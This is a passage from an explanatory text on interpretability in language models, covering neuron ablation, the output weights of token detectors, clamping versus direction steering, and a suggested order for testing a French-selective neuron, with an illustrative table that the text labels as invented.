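The ablations also don't establish that units shared across phenomena serve a common function. The researchers ablated all the units selected for a phenomenon and measured the damage to that phenomenon, and they say the role of the shared units needs further testing. One could ablate only the units that several kinds of agreement have in common. If those units apply a general rule of agreement, the model should get worse at all of those kinds, while its performance on other grammar should mostly hold.

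### Chinese and English neurons in 17 models

Wu and colleagues compared the effects of ablation on two languages. They used 32 sentences in each language to find Chinese- and English-selective MLP neurons, set the top fraction to zero, and measured the loss on 12 other sentences in each language. Their main ranking used an estimate of how much each neuron affects the loss:

attribution = average of |a × ∂L/∂a|

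where a is the neuron's activation and L is the loss. For small changes, a × ∂L/∂a approximates how much the loss would change if the activation went to zero. The advantage is that one backward pass through the network gives an estimate for every neuron, so nobody has to ablate them one at a time.

Ablating the Chinese-selective neurons raised the loss on Chinese significantly more than on English in all 17 models. The difference ranged from 1.0 in Qwen3-14B to 9.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. In one example from the Llama model, the loss on a Chinese sentence rose by 10.7 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 44,000 times less probable. The loss on an English sentence rose by 0.5.

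Ablating the English-selective neurons hurt performance on English significantly more than on Chinese in only five models: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B, Ministral-8B and Gemma-2-27B. In Llama-3.1-70B, ablating them raised the loss on Chinese by 4.2 more than on English.

One possible reason is that Chinese is more fragile in these models, so that almost any serious damage affects it more. Suppose ablating a language's neurons raises the loss on that language by s more than on the other, and that every ablation also raises the loss on Chinese by an extra b. The measured differences are then

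Chinese-selective neurons: s + b

English-selective neurons: s − b

and adding them cancels b. For Llama-3.1-70B, the differences are 8.8 and −4.2, which gives an s of 2.3 and a b of 6.5. On this account, the model does have neurons specific to each language, but the difference in fragility hides the effect for English. Wu and colleagues tested the sum of the two differences and found it significantly positive in every model. The sum alone doesn't show that English-selective neurons matter more to English than to Chinese, since in Llama-3.1-70B the opposite was true.

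The choice of ranking also affected the result. In nine models, Wu and colleagues reselected the neurons by the difference between their activations on the two languages. The Chinese effect was then significant in seven models (the exceptions were two Qwen models), and the English effect was also significant in seven. They say that the asymmetry flips, but these counts show no asymmetry.

The activation-based ranking is the better test of whether selective units matter, because it uses only what the neurons respond to. The gradient-based ranking chooses neurons by their estimated effect on the loss, so ablating them should raise the loss. The activation-based ranking still identified neurons with a language-specific effect in most of the nine models, though the small test set makes the exact counts uncertain.

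### What a token detector writes

Ablation measures how much a unit matters, but the unit's output weights can suggest what it does. If an MLP neuron has activation a and output vector w, and e is the final layer's vector for a token, the neuron's direct contribution to that token's score is

a × (w · e)

leaving out the final rescaling. A positive product promotes the token and a negative one suppresses it.

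Voita and colleagues computed this product for the token detectors in OPT and found that over 80% of them suppress the tokens they detect. In the 66-billion-parameter model, for example, a neuron that detects "school" promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", and the tokens it suppresses most are forms of "school". Another neuron detects "weather", promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and suppresses "weather".

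This makes sense because the residual stream at each position starts out representing the current token and has to end up predicting the next one, which is rarely the same word. After "weather", for example, "patterns" is much more likely than a second "weather". Voita and colleagues argue that the detectors help by removing information about the current token from the stream, whereas earlier work had assumed that later additions obscured it.

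The calculation gives only the direct effect, and many later layers can respond to these early neurons' output. Even so, the weights show that a tuning curve can be a misleading guide to function. For a neuron that responds only to "weather", the weights suggest that raising its activation would make that word less likely, whereas an experimenter who saw only the tuning curve might expect the model to write about the weather. Ablating the neuron might leave the model's knowledge of the weather intact and make the model slightly more likely to repeat the word.

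### Clamping one neuron and steering with many

Clamping fixes a unit at a chosen value, usually a high one, regardless of the text. Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary for an effect, while clamping it to a high value tests whether it is sufficient. Wu and colleagues clamped the MLP neurons most selective for single concepts, such as Paris, and found that this degraded the models' output without inducing the concept. They give no figures for this result, so it is hard to tell how many neurons they tried or how strongly they clamped them.

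They had more success with directions that combine many units. To find a direction for Paris, they took the average residual-stream vector on sentences about Paris and subtracted the average on neutral sentences. They then changed each vector h in a chosen layer to

h′ = h + c × ‖h‖ × d

where d is the direction scaled to length 1 and c sets the strength. With a c of 0.2, Llama-3.1-8B turned an everyday story about a woman drinking coffee into one with a view of the Eiffel Tower. With a c of 0.35, it wrote "Parisian" over and over.

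Wu and colleagues set three conditions for showing that a direction is specific to its concept, because a change in the output isn't enough. For example, the Paris direction had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, between 71% and 100% of 24 concepts passed. The researchers had chosen the layer and strength using other concepts. However, many of the sentences used to find each direction named the concept, and the test measured the probability of words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", so some directions may promote a few particular words more than the concept as a whole.

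One neuron might fail where a direction succeeds because the neuron's output vector may point mostly elsewhere. Suppose the Paris direction is an equal mixture of 100 neurons' output vectors, all perpendicular to one another. Each neuron's vector then has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction. To push the stream equally far towards Paris, a single neuron has to add a vector ten times as long, with 99% of its squared length pointing elsewhere. For a c of 0.2, that vector would be twice as long as h, and the model's output would probably break down before the concept appeared.

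### An order for the tests

Suppose an experimenter has found a neuron in Gemma-2-2B that responds mainly to French, and has confirmed this on held-out text. The first test is to ablate it and compare the increase in loss on French text with the increases from ablating each of a few hundred random neurons from the same layer with similar firing rates and output sizes. Output size is the neuron's typical activation multiplied by the length of its output vector. If 3 of 200 matched neurons raise the loss by at least as much when ablated, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(200 + 1), or 0.02.

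A sensible test replaces the neuron's activation with each of two values in turn, zero and its mean on languages other than French. Zero may be unusual for some neurons, while the mean removes the response to French but keeps the rest of the neuron's usual contribution. Either replacement can do more damage than the other. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing units with their means did more damage than replacing them with zero.

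The next step is to measure the damage separately for each language. The table gives invented results for the rise in loss.

| Neurons ablated | French | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| The French neuron | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| One matched neuron | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| The ten most French-selective neurons | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Ten matched neurons | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

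Ablating the French neuron damages the model's French ten times as much as ablating a typical matched neuron. But if the test text were 1% French and 99% English, the overall rise would be 0.0012 for the French neuron and 0.0010 for the matched one, and the experimenter would probably miss the difference. Ablating neurons selective for Spanish and English as well would show whether the model's French is just easier to damage.

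The experimenter next ablates the neurons as a group, because individual neurons may be redundant. If ablating any one of the ten neurons raises the loss on French by at most 0.020, their separate effects add up to at most 0.200. Ablating the whole group raises it by 0.350, so some of the neurons probably compensate for one another. The experimenter can keep enlarging the group as long as ablating matched random groups does little damage. Once that also does serious damage, as it did at 5% in the study of grammar, the comparison is no longer informative.

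Clamping comes last because it is the easiest test to misread. The experimenter should write down a prediction from the output weights beforehand, since the neuron may suppress the tokens that activate it. The clamped value should start within the range the neuron reaches on real French text, because an extreme value can disrupt the model whatever the neuron does. Clamps on matched neurons should add vectors of the same length. The score should compare French words with Spanish ones to distinguish a push towards French from a general push away from English.

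If ablation damages French but clamping doesn't produce it, the neuron is probably one contributor among many. If clamping produces French but ablation does no damage, other units may be doing the same job, or the clamp may have created an effect that the neuron doesn't have in normal use. Repeating the ablation with larger groups of units can help distinguish these explanations.
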